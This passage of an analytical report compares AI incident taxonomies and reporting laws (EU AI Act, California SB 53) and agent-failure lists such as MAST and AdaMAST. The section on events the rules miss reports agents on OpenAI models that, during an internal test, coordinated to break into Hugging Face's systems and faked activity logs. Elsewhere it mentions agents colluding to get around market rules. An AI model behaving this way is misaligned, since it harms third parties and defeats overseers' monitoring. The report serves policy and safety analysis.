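Misuse is also the objective that NIST adds for generative AI, but NIST's category requires an attacker to get around a restriction. Li and colleagues' category of malicious use has no such condition, and it includes tools built specifically to create pornographic images of others without consent. An analyst who treated the two categories as equivalent because of their names would misclassify many incidents. Misuse also does not require a separate taxonomy, since the MIT domain taxonomy already has a domain for "malicious actors and misuse"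 that applies to every kind of AI.

If differences in how systems fail justify separate lists, two lists may be too few. Li and colleagues found that hallucination was common in systems that produce text, while malicious use was the most common failure mode for images, audio, video and combinations of these. They conclude that effective AI governance must be specific to the application. By that reasoning, a hospital's report-writing assistant might have more in common with the hospital's classifier than with an image generator. Li and colleagues' taxonomy, however, covers the assistant and the image generator but excludes the classifier.

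In the X-ray example, the assistant's invented scan is plainly a hallucination, and if the doctor relied on it without checking, it is also a case of improper use. For a hospital, these labels are more informative than the MIT taxonomy's "false or misleading information" because they separate the system's mistake from the doctor's. The missed pneumonia is harder to classify. If the assistant wrote that the lungs were clear, that false claim counts as hallucination. If its report did not mention the infection, none of the 14 modes fits well, and a coder might have to settle for failure to comply with contextual norms.

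The hospital would record the classifier's missed pneumonia as a false negative in a different taxonomy. A manager deciding whether to replace the classifier with the assistant would want to know how often each one misses the disease, and two unconnected taxonomies would make this harder to find out. A crosswalk between the two could help, and one back to Raji and colleagues' taxonomy would be fairly easy to write for the three failure modes that came from a single older category.

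### Separate reporting duties in law

Lawmakers have also treated some general-purpose models separately. The European Union's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, which the law firm Latham & Watkins describes as those that EU lawmakers consider a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose effects could spread across the EU.

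The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 covered only Article 73 and came with a reporting template (European Commission, 2025). That November, the Commission published a different template for general-purpose models. *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (MLex, 2025) reports that the Commission said this would promote consistent and transparent reporting.

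California passed SB 53, a law on frontier models, in the same month as the EU's draft guidance. The text in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later modifications. A foundation model is one that its developer trained on broad data, designed for general output and made adaptable to many tasks. Developers of frontier models must report any "critical safety incident" to the state.

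The three duties compare as follows:

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | California: frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What developers report** | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| **Who receives the report** | National authorities | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
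| **Deadline** | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | "Without undue delay" | 15 days |
| **Position in December 2026** | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | In force | In force |

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, California shortens the deadline to 24 hours and requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The postponement comes from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists the new dates for the Act's duties on high-risk systems. Article 73 covers only those systems, so it probably has little practical effect before those dates. The reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. For now, the Act's reporting rules apply mainly to general-purpose models, while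 a fault in a medical classifier would reach regulators through the older rules for medical devices.

These laws are weaker evidence for separate taxonomies than they first appear. The two EU duties differ in who reports, to whom and on which form, but both concern "serious incidents", a term the Act defines once. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. These are categories of harm, and they apply equally to the classifier and the assistant. The Commission also aims to align Article 73 reporting with an international framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) where possible.

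The legal categories also don't correspond to narrow and general systems. A company could build a high-risk medical product on a general-purpose model. If the product caused a patient's death, two companies might each have to report it on a different form. Latham & Watkins recommend that any firm subject to both regimes align its reporting where possible.

California went further and wrote a separate definition of an incident. It has four parts:

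1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

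A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

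The fourth part of California's definition is the best argument for a definition specific to advanced models. It can include deception that has not yet hurt anyone, whereas the EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm to have happened. A pneumonia classifier has no way to deceive its developer. Sidhu and colleagues report that New York adopted California's definition in the final version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

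### Events that the rules miss

Critics reply that rules written for one kind of model can miss important events. In July 2026, for example, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is a general-purpose model set up to take actions over many steps. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

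In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Pho (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave notes for each other, and 700 joined the attack. Some also faked parts of their activity logs. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

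The breach falls outside the first three parts of California's definition because there were no reports of deaths or injuries, or of damage anywhere near $1 billion. The fourth part is less clear. Faking logs looks like deception that subverts monitoring. The definition makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception, but this evaluation tested cybersecurity skill. Officials could still have decided that the episode did not demonstrate a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe, since that phrase leaves a lot to judgement.

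Other schemes also have trouble with the breach. One reasonable way to classify it is:

| Scheme | Scope | Where the breach belongs |
|---|---|---|
| MIT taxonomies | All AI | Caused by AI, intentional, before deployment, under "AI system safety, failures and limitations" |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Attacks on predictive and generative AI | Nowhere, because the AI was the attacker and not the target |
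| Li and colleagues | Harm involving generative AI | Closest to "failure of safety guardrails" |
| SB 53 | Frontier models | Below the threshold, according to state officials |

The breach fits into the MIT taxonomies, which cover every kind of AI, but much about it is hard to tell from their labels. Li and colleagues' mode is hardly more informative, because a coder would also use it for a chatbot whose filter let through an offensive joke. Malicious use does not fit, because no person set out to do harm. A taxonomy for generative AI can therefore be as coarse as one for all AI when systems start to behave in new ways. Microsoft has published a separate taxonomy for agents, which would add a third list to the two that most supporters of a split have in mind.

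SB 53 applies to companies like OpenAI, and California's stated objection was to the law's threshold for reporting hacks. The San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that lawmakers had weakened that provision so that it applied only when physical harm occurred. A law for all AI systems with the same threshold would not have covered the breach either, so the breach does not show that California was wrong to single out frontier models.

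*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends changing which events count as reportable so that developers report near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI adds that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, which fell below California's reporting threshold.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object more directly to rules based on the kind of model. Writing for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab about New York's law, they argue that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for agents, because how dangerous an agent is depends on how independently it acts, where people deploy it and which tools it can use. Two agents built on the same model could differ in all of these. As developers learn to build capable models with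 less computing power, a fixed threshold will also exclude models as capable as those it once covered.

Matias and Zhang describe a case that SB 53's reporting threshold would miss. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available AI models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A developer may never learn what people do with a model that anyone can download, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend to everyone involved in deploying a system. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold but does not require it. Matias and Zhang also warn that reports will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting incidents and analysing them afterwards.

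Defenders of the narrower approach reasonably argue that a short list of grave incidents suits the purpose of SB 53. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. Lawmakers wanted to learn about the most dangerous events without burdening smaller companies. They also expected the categories to become outdated, and required the state's Department of Technology to review every year, starting in January 2027, whether the definition of a frontier model still captures the most advanced ones.

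That annual review covers which models and developers the law applies to, but the law does not require a similar review of what counts as a critical safety incident. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53. In November 2026 a state report recommended broader incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Neither proposal has changed the threshold that officials applied to the breach.

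## The case for a shared upper layer, or for several taxonomies used together

Two compromises are meant to combine the advantages of common and separate taxonomies. One is a *shared upper layer* of broad headings with local codes beneath them. The other is *multiple labelling*, in which annotators classify each incident under several complete taxonomies.

A hospital that chose a shared layer would have one list of codes for its pneumonia classifier and another for its assistant, both under the same headings. With multiple labelling, it would keep a single log of failures and could label each entry by cause in one taxonomy and by harm in another. It could also do both, but evidence that one approach works is not evidence that the other does.

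### A fixed list for agents

Research on AI agents offers a test of the shared layer, because the same group of researchers has built both a fixed list of failures and a method for making tailored ones. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, introduced the fixed list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It covers systems in which several language-model agents work together. The researchers based it on a close analysis of 150 *traces*, which are step-by-step records of what the agents wrote and did. MAST has 14 codes in three categories:

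| Category | Codes |
|---|---|
| **System design** | Disobeying the task specification, disobeying the role specification, step repetition, loss of conversation history, missing termination conditions |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | Conversation reset, failure to ask for clarification, task derailment, information withholding, ignoring another agent's input, mismatch between reasoning and action |
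| **Task verification** | Premature termination, no or incomplete verification, incorrect verification |

A dataset released with *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* contains more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven agent frameworks. Later papers, including *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), have adopted its failure codes, known as MAST. A fixed list of codes lets researchers compare systems in the same terms. For example, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to investigations by agents running on three different models. For all three, the code "incorrect verification" best separated failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

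However, a general list cannot name failures that depend on a particular job. An agent in a programming contest might take the best-looking option at every step when the problem requires it to plan ahead. An agent answering physics questions might produce a tidy calculation that breaks a law of physics. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) give both examples in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* and argue that people can find such categories only by studying the system in question.

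### How AdaMAST builds a list

Their method, AdaMAST, keeps three fixed headings and generates the codes beneath them from each system's own traces. The headings, or *axes*, divide failures by what someone would have to fix:

- **System-level:** the software that runs and connects the agents.
- **Role-specific:** the way one agent, such as a checker, does its part.
- **Domain-specific:** the agents' knowledge of the task.

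Each code has a name, a description and a pattern of evidence to look for. Language models do nearly all the work, and no person writes a code or labels a trace. In outline, the process is as follows:

1. Study a sample of traces to learn the subject, its vocabulary and its common errors.
2. Work out what role each agent plays. A simple program also picks out signs of trouble such as loops, refusals and tool errors.
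3. Propose codes for each axis. System-level and domain-specific codes can start from a language model's general expectations, but they stay on the list only if the traces contain evidence for them. Role-specific codes come entirely from the traces.
4. Consolidate the list by merging duplicates, moving misplaced codes and filling gaps.
5. Have four language models label five traces that played no part in building the list. Accept the list if their mean kappa is at least 0.75 and coverage is at least 0.70. Otherwise merge, add or relabel codes and try again, for up to five rounds.
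6. When the system changes, check the list against recent traces and revise it in the same way.

Consolidation usually shortens the list of codes. Across 203 complete runs of the process, the median length fell from 24 to 20, although 15 lists grew.

The agreement test in step 5 measures agreement only on broad areas of failure, so a list can pass even if the annotators often choose different codes within an area. Cemri and colleagues note that passing shows only that annotators can apply the list consistently, not that its codes are correct.

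This process produces very different lists for different systems. A competitive programming system with separate agents for solving, reviewing and classifying problems got 25 codes, 13 of them role-specific. A simpler system for university mathematics got 13 codes, none of them role-specific. A simulated marketplace got a code for "negotiation leverage failure", which would be of no use for the other two systems.

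### How much the lists overlap

Cemri and colleagues compared the lists for competitive programming, command-line tasks, science questions, university mathematics, reading comprehension and the marketplace. The mean Jaccard overlap between pairs of these six lists was 0.14. Two lists of equal length have that overlap when they share a quarter of their codes. The researchers argue that if one fixed list were enough, the process would keep producing it.

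This is good evidence that the process produces different lists for different systems, but weaker evidence that the systems fail differently. Language models may label similar failures differently, and the paper doesn't explain when two differently worded codes count as the same. The final lists ranged from 13 to 44 codes, and such differences in length also lower the score.

Cemri and colleagues do not report how much two lists overlap when the process runs twice on the same domain, and this baseline is the most useful missing number. If such pairs scored 0.80, the low overlap between domains would reflect real differences, but if they scored 0.20, most of the variation would come from the process itself.

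The researchers then mapped every list onto a fixed set of broad failure families, such as looping, running out of context and breaking the required format. The mean overlap rose to 0.50. Two lists of equal length with that overlap share two-thirds of their families.

Some increase in overlap was inevitable because broader categories are easier to share. If every list consisted of the single category "failure", the overlap would be 1 but uninformative. The overlap of 0.50 shows that some broad families recur across these six agent systems, as a shared layer requires, but not that the families are specific enough to help anyone fix a system or that they would suit systems that are not agents.

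A further comparison used only the system-level codes, which should be the most general. Their mean overlap was 0.47, but it ranged from identical sets for the science and marketplace systems to no shared codes for competitive programming and reading comprehension. The programming system's codes were mostly about tools and software dependencies. These results favour sharing broad families rather than a core set of detailed codes, since even the codes about software infrastructure did not always carry over from one system to another.

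### Whether tailored lists work better

Cemri and colleagues also tested whether a tailored list helps agents more than MAST does. They gave coding agents 50 bug-fixing tasks from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified Mini. At set points, the agent stopped, checked its recent work for the failures on its list and repaired any it found. The table gives the share of tasks the agents solved:

| | Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | SWE-agent with GPT-5 |
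|---|---|---|
| **Attempts per condition** | 150 (three runs of 50 tasks) | 50 (one run) |
| **No added checks** | 64.0% | 50% |
| **Checks with free-text reflection** | Not tested | 60% |
| **Checks with MAST** | 67.3% | 68% |
| **Checks with the tailored list** | 70.7% | 70% |

The tailored list came first in both setups, but it led MAST by only 5 successes in 150 attempts with Claude Code and by one task with SWE-agent. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. With SWE-agent, MAST improved the success rate by 18 percentage points over the agent with no added checks, and the tailored list improved it by 20, so most of the benefit was available without tailoring.

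A larger test used 655 mathematics olympiad problems. The list guided an automated search for a better arrangement of agents, and the researchers then tested the best arrangement on problems the search had not used. The arrangement found with the tailored list solved 91.9%, which is 16 more problems than the arrangement found with MAST, at 89.5%. The arrangement found with free-text feedback solved 87.9%. Each figure comes from a single search, and a second search with the same list might have found a better or worse arrangement.

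In a third test, a language model used the codes to pick the best of five attempts at command-line tasks. The tailored list beat MAST by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points across three setups. But a list made for olympiad mathematics did about as well as the tailored list. On one setup the mathematics list scored 74.2% and the tailored list 73.0%, and on another both scored 72.4%. The advantage over MAST in this test is therefore unlikely to come from how closely the codes fit the domain. Cemri and colleagues attribute much of the result to the selection software around the codes.

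There is also little evidence that the three axes themselves improve performance. The full taxonomy scored 3.3 percentage points higher than a flat list of codes on mathematics and 1.7 points higher on science questions, but neither difference was statistically conclusive. The final lists for both domains contain no role-specific codes, so the comparison probably tested only two of the three axes.

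Supporters of a shared layer can fairly reply that its main purpose is to make systems comparable, which none of these tests measured. Common headings would be worth having even if agents worked equally well without them, as long as people could learn something by comparing totals under each heading. The more serious limit is that every system in the study was built on language models, so the results can't show whether the same axes suit a narrow system such as the pneumonia classifier.

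### A shared layer for the hospital

The hospital could try the three axes on its own two systems. Suppose its assistant consists of two agents, one that writes reports and one that checks them. The hospital's codes might look like this:

| Axis | Classifier | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **System-level** | Receives the wrong patient's X-ray | Gets no warning that there is no earlier scan on file |
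| **Role-specific** | None | Checker approves a comparison with a scan that does not exist |
| **Domain-specific** | Misses pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease | Misses pneumonia when the doctor asks about something else |

The two kinds of missed pneumonia both fall under "domain-specific", but so would a false alarm or a recommendation for the wrong drug. A manager could not tell from the totals for that heading which system misses more pneumonia. The hospital would need a middle level between the axes and the local codes, with families such as "missed finding" and "false alarm". IMDRF's "False Negative Result" could serve as one of these families.

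Grouping local codes into such families seems feasible, at least for agents. Cemri and colleagues generated 29 codes for a set of traces that human experts had already annotated using a hand-written list of 20 categories. They found a clear counterpart in that list for 28 of the 29 codes. Six of the new codes, including one for confusing two people or things and one for using the wrong date, fell under one older category, "incorrect problem identification". An engineer could use the detailed codes while a manager counted the broader categories.

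The classifier is a harder case because its record of each patient is just an image and a flag, with no written steps from which to generate codes. Engineers would have to look for patterns in other ways, such as comparing its error rates for patients of different ages or with different illnesses.

The remedies also differ. AdaMAST is meant to improve systems without retraining the underlying model, so its domain-specific axis covers missing knowledge that someone can supply in instructions or through changes to the surrounding software. A classifier that has seen too few elderly patients needs better training data. The hospital could stretch "domain-specific" to include failures that require retraining, but then an engineer could no longer tell from the heading what kind of repair to make. Otherwise, it would need a fourth axis for training, which would be empty in every list AdaMAST has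 produced so far.

### Several labels for one incident

Multiple labelling avoids the need to agree on headings. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) explains how the AI Incident Database, which was modelled on two older databases, adopted it. The first covers aviation accidents, which share a well-defined context. People can use AI in any context, so McGregor wanted a design that others could extend. The second, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, gives each known software security weakness a shared reference number and leaves classification to others.

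The AI Incident Database likewise numbers each incident and gathers all reports of it in one place. It records facts such as dates and sources for every report. Any partner organisation can add its own taxonomy, with a prefix on each label to show where it came from. In McGregor's illustration, a fairness group might label incidents "Fairness:RacialBias" while a consultancy uses "Industry:Policing". Users could filter by both at once.

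McGregor's main reason, given in a 2021 post for the AI Incident Database, was that "reasonable parties will have well-founded reasons" to report or classify an incident differently. The database's third incident, the crashes of Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft, had 18 reports by 2020, and people disagreed about how much technical or human factors were to blame. A single taxonomy of causes would require settling that question. With two taxonomies, an engineer and a specialist in pilot training could each record their own analysis of the same crash.

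Multiple labelling was also easier to adopt than a single taxonomy. The Partnership on AI, which ran the project, had both companies and civil society groups on its board. In 2018, some of its members considered endorsing a Google competition to reduce bias in image classifiers, but could not because they disagreed about whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people at all. An organisation with such divided members was unlikely to agree on one taxonomy for every incident. This does not show that multiple labelling produces better data.

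Sidhu and colleagues argue more generally that several taxonomies can coexist because people use them to answer different questions. A taxonomy of causes helps an engineer work out why an incident happened, and a taxonomy of harms helps a regulator see who was hurt and how. When two countries define "incident" differently, however, the conflict causes friction because a definition determines what companies have to report, and someone must eventually reconcile the two.

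The hospital's failures illustrate this well. One reasonable set of labels is:

| Taxonomy | Classifier misses pneumonia | Assistant invents earlier scan |
|---|---|---|
| **GMF (technical cause)** | Distributional Bias, if the training data included too few elderly patients | Misinformation Generation Hazard |
| **CSET (harm)** | Harm to physical health, if the man gets worse | No harm, if the doctor ignores the comparison |
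| **MIT (domain)** | Lack of capability or robustness | False or misleading information |
| **Li and colleagues (failure of generative AI)** | Outside its scope | Hallucination |

No single row would be enough for everyone who needs the record, since an engineer would start with the first row and a safety regulator with the second. The last row is useful even though it does not apply to the classifier, because nobody relies on that taxonomy to cover every system.

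The distinction between definitions and taxonomies is less clear in law. Sidhu and colleagues explain that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but ten days to report a death. Two regulators who agreed on the definition of a serious incident could still disagree about which category an incident belongs to. Giving the incident several labels would not help, because the company needs to know which deadline applies.

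Taxonomies also do not always cover separate questions. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that MIT's causal and domain taxonomies do not cleanly separate causes from effects. The domain "AI system safety, failures and limitations" can be a cause of harm. If an analyst found that this domain was associated with incidents caused by AI rather than by humans, the overlap between the taxonomies might partly explain the association. When two taxonomies cover the same question, such as two lists of harms, someone has to choose between their totals.

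Finally, extra labels are useful only if annotators add them. The 2024 counts by Paeth and colleagues imply that at most about a quarter of the database's incidents had both CSET and GMF labels, and possibly none did. Anyone studying which technical causes lead to which harms could use only the incidents with both.

Automatic labelling has reduced this problem. The MIT AI Risk Repository now displays each incident's cause, domain and severity of harm alongside its risk level under the AI Act. Another remedy is to make some labels compulsory. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) requires details of how an agent failed. It describes the AI Incident Database as covering these details only partly, through optional fields.

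### Crosswalks between taxonomies

Both compromises depend on translating categories from one taxonomy to another. With a shared layer, someone has to match local codes to common families. With multiple labelling, most incidents will lack labels from at least one taxonomy. A crosswalk can help in both cases, ideally one that also records whether two categories are equivalent, one is broader than the other, or they are only loosely connected.

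*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at IBM linked the company's taxonomy of AI risks to several others, including the MIT repository, NIST's risk management framework and a list of language model risks from the software security organisation OWASP. The team published the links in a standard machine-readable format, and anyone can contribute more.

The entry for IBM's "hallucination" category shows why the type of relation matters. It lists two related risks, "confabulation" from NIST and "overreliance" from OWASP. Confabulation is nearly a synonym for hallucination, but overreliance is something a user does. In the hospital, the assistant's invented scan is a confabulation, and the doctor overrelies on the assistant by believing it. An analyst who treated every link as an equivalence would count the doctor's mistake as the assistant's. They might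 also conclude that the NIST and OWASP categories are equivalent to each other, because both link to IBM's category.

Taxonomies that sort by different principles are especially hard to connect. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) notes that IBM groups risks mainly by the stage at which they arise, such as input or output, while regulators group them by harm. The same output risk could lead to an injury, a financial loss or neither, so it has no single counterpart on a regulator's list. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) says the Eticas taxonomy is easier to use for compliance because it comes with a mapping to the AI Act and other standards.

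#### What a crosswalk loses

Even two lists of failures in language-model agents can match only in part, as a crosswalk to MAST shows. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act for different people or organisations, such as a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's agent. It identifies 20 failure modes and gives an approximate mapping to MAST codes. Thirteen of the modes correspond to nine MAST codes. The other seven, including collusion between agents to get around the rules of a market, have no counterpart. Three MAST codes, such as "conversation reset", do not apply to these agents because they assume that the agents share a single process.

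When several categories map to one, people can add their counts together but cannot split the total again. Shekkizhar and colleagues match two of their failure modes to MAST's "failure to ask for clarification". In one, an agent never contacts a colleague who has the documents it needs. In the other, the agent contacts the colleague but asks for an analysis of its own documents instead of the colleague's. If there were 30 failures of the first kind and 10 of the second, a report using MAST would show only a total of 40, although the two problems may need different fixes.

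The nearest match can even be an opposite. MAST's "information withholding" means an agent fails to share something it should have. Shekkizhar and colleagues match it to a mode in which an agent reveals something it should have kept private. They mark the relation as "reframed" to warn readers that the meaning has changed. Anyone who copied the crosswalk without the relation column would count agents that share too much together with agents that share too little.

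Translating between taxonomies loses the most information when categories map many to many. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a system for monitoring groups of agents, connects hallucination to the MAST codes "conversation reset", "task derailment" and "mismatch between reasoning and action". It also connects each of those codes to at least one kind of deliberate attack. A count of hallucinations therefore can't be converted into a count for any one of those codes, or the reverse.

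The hospital would have the same difficulty comparing its two systems if it labeled the classifier's errors with IMDRF's codes and the assistant's with Li and colleagues' taxonomy. Under the latter, a missed pneumonia could count as either a hallucination or a failure to comply with contextual norms, and both categories also include other errors, such as invented scans and gibberish. If the assistant's log shows 30 hallucinations and 20 failures to comply with norms, the assistant could have missed anywhere from 0 to 50 pneumonias.

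Multiple labelling would fill this gap. If annotators had also given each of the 50 failures an IMDRF code, the hospital could count the false negatives directly. Labelling only a random sample both ways would take less work and still give a rough estimate. For instance, if 6 out of 10 sampled hallucinations were missed pneumonias, the hospital could estimate that about 18 of the 30 were. The hospital would need a new sample whenever the assistant changed, because an update that stopped it inventing scans would change the share of its hallucinations that were missed diagnoses.

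## Whether failure can be classified when the task is not fixed

A crosswalk can only translate categories that somebody has already defined, and the first disagreement is over where those categories come from. For some tasks, an engineer can list every possible error before running a system by comparing its possible outputs with the correct ones. The Frontier Model Forum's X-ray comparison suggests that this works for narrow systems but not for general-purpose models. Supporters of a single framework can reply that whether errors can be listed in advance depends on the task, and that a general-purpose model doing the same task as a narrow system can make only the same errors.

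### Errors that follow from the task

The pneumonia classifier's two possible errors belong to a set of 2 × 2 = 4 outcomes, because each of its two outputs can be right or wrong. Suppose it reads the X-rays of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia:

| | Patient has pneumonia | Patient does not have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | 80 true positives | 90 false positives |
| **No flag** | 20 false negatives | 810 true negatives |

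Another patient would add one to some cell, but no patient could create a fifth cell, so the list needs no "other" class.

The method also works for tasks with more possible answers. If a system must choose one of k answers and exactly one is right, there are k × k combinations of chosen answer and right answer. The system is right in k of them, which leaves k(k − 1) kinds of error. A classifier that chooses between healthy, pneumonia and tuberculosis can go wrong in 3 × 2 = 6 ways, such as calling tuberculosis pneumonia. If the hospital also lets it answer "unreadable", someone has to decide when that answer is correct, and the list of errors depends on that decision.

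To derive errors this way, an engineer has to know the system's possible outputs, the correct answer for each input, and how to compare the two. The type of system does not matter, so the classifier's list of errors also applies to an assistant that may answer only yes or no.

### Object detection

Comparison is harder when the output has several parts. An object detector draws boxes around things in an image, labels each box and gives it a confidence score. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) defines six types of error for this task.

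They measure how well a box fits by its Jaccard overlap with the true box, counting area instead of list items. Suppose the true box is 10 units square and the detector draws one of the same size, 5 units too far to the right. The boxes share 50 square units and together cover 150, so the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. If the detector's box were 2 units off, the overlap would be 80/120, or 0.67. By default, a box needs an overlap of at least 0.5 and the right label to count as correct.

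The hospital might use a detector that marks patches of pneumonia and broken ribs. Its possible errors would be:

| Error | Overlap with a true object | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Classification** | At least 0.5, wrong label | Puts a good box around a broken rib but labels it pneumonia |
| **Localisation** | 0.1 to 0.5, right label | Labels pneumonia correctly, but the box covers only a corner of it |
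| **Both** | 0.1 to 0.5, wrong label | Covers part of a broken rib and labels it pneumonia |
| **Duplicate** | At least 0.5, right label, but a higher-scoring box already matches the object | Marks the same patch of pneumonia twice |
| **Background** | 0.1 or less with every object | Marks healthy lung as pneumonia |
| **Missed** | No box that would count as a classification or localisation error | Leaves a broken rib unmarked |

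For each error type on their list, Bolya and colleagues define a correction, such as deleting the duplicate or moving the box to the right place. They defined the types and corrections so that applying all six corrections together always gives the detector a perfect score on mean average precision, the field's standard measure. They use this perfect score to check that the list leaves out no errors.

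A complete list still involves choices. The limits of 0.5 and 0.1 are conventions, and a box with an overlap of 0.49 is hardly worse than one with 0.51. A badly placed box that covers most of a broken rib and a little of some nearby pneumonia can meet two of the definitions, so the software needs a rule for which to apply. Bolya and colleagues also offer a second complete list, a simple split into false positives and false negatives, and correcting both also gives a perfect score.

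How much each type of error matters is a separate question, and the answer can depend on how it is measured. Suppose a detector draws 10 correct boxes, 10 duplicates and 10 boxes on background. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, is 33%. Deleting the duplicates raises precision to 50%, and deleting the background boxes next raises it to 100%. Background errors seem to lower precision by 50 points and duplicates by only 17, but deleting them in the opposite order swaps the two figures. Bolya and colleagues found that an older toolkit exaggerated background errors in this way because it corrected them late in the sequence. They instead measure each correction from the detector's original output, which in this example gives 17 points for both.

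Even then, the figures do not show which errors a user should care about. Bolya and colleagues point out that in tumour detection, the right label arguably matters more than the exact position, because a person can correct the position by hand. A robot grasping an object needs a precise position. The two applications can therefore use the same six error categories but rank them differently.

The list carries over to new images as long as the task stays the same. *Underwater Object Detection in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the six types for detectors that work on underwater images. When the task changes, the list has to change too. *TIVE* (2022) introduces a separate toolbox for systems that outline objects in video and follow them from frame to frame. Such a system could outline two fish perfectly in every frame and still mix them up halfway through, and a list for still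 images has no category for that error. *Black-box Error Diagnosis in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2022) describes another tool, for a task whose labels combine a verb and an object. It has separate categories for labels that get only the verb right and labels that get only the object right.

All of these are failure modes, and knowing the task is not enough to identify their causes. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) looked inside detectors to find out why they miss objects. It found that the errors TIDE counts as localisation errors came mainly from the part of the detector that classifies objects. An engineer who saw many localisation errors and rebuilt the part that positions the boxes would probably be repairing the wrong component. A complete list of failure modes therefore does not give supporters of a single framework the shared list of causes that GMF was meant to provide.

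### Translation

A text has no single correct translation, but the source limits what a translation may say. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt set out in 2014, is a catalogue of translation errors from which evaluators choose the categories they need. Annotators mark each error in a translation and record its category and severity.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators judge machine translations using MQM. The main error categories included accuracy, fluency, terminology and style, with subcategories such as omission and grammar. Most major errors had a weight of 5 and most minor errors a weight of 1. Minor punctuation errors had a weight of 0.1, and text too garbled to identify separate errors had a weight of 25.

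A hospital leaflet shows how the scoring works. The German sentence "Der Patient darf das Medikament nicht vor dem Essen einnehmen" means that the patient must not take the medicine before eating. Suppose a system translates it as "The patient may take the medicine before to eat." An annotator could mark two errors:

| Error | Category | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" is missing | Accuracy: omission | Major | 5 |
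| "Before to eat" | Fluency: grammar | Minor | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **6** |

Lower scores are better. A translation that kept "not" but made the same grammatical mistake would score 1. The weights are a general judgement about how much errors matter, but a hospital might reasonably want a missing "not" in its instructions to count for far more than five grammatical slips.

MQM is less tidy than TIDE. Its categories don't come from listing every possible pair of source and translation, and the version that Freitag and colleagues used has an "other" class. But it is stable, because the same categories suit very different systems.

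Evaluators have applied MQM to language models for several years. *Prompting PaLM for Translation* (Vilar, Freitag and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare Google's language model PaLM with specialised translation systems. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2024 round of an annual machine translation competition, which included MQM annotations of general-purpose models and specialised translation systems for three language pairs. Annotators can mark an error, such as a missing "not", without knowing which kind of system made it.

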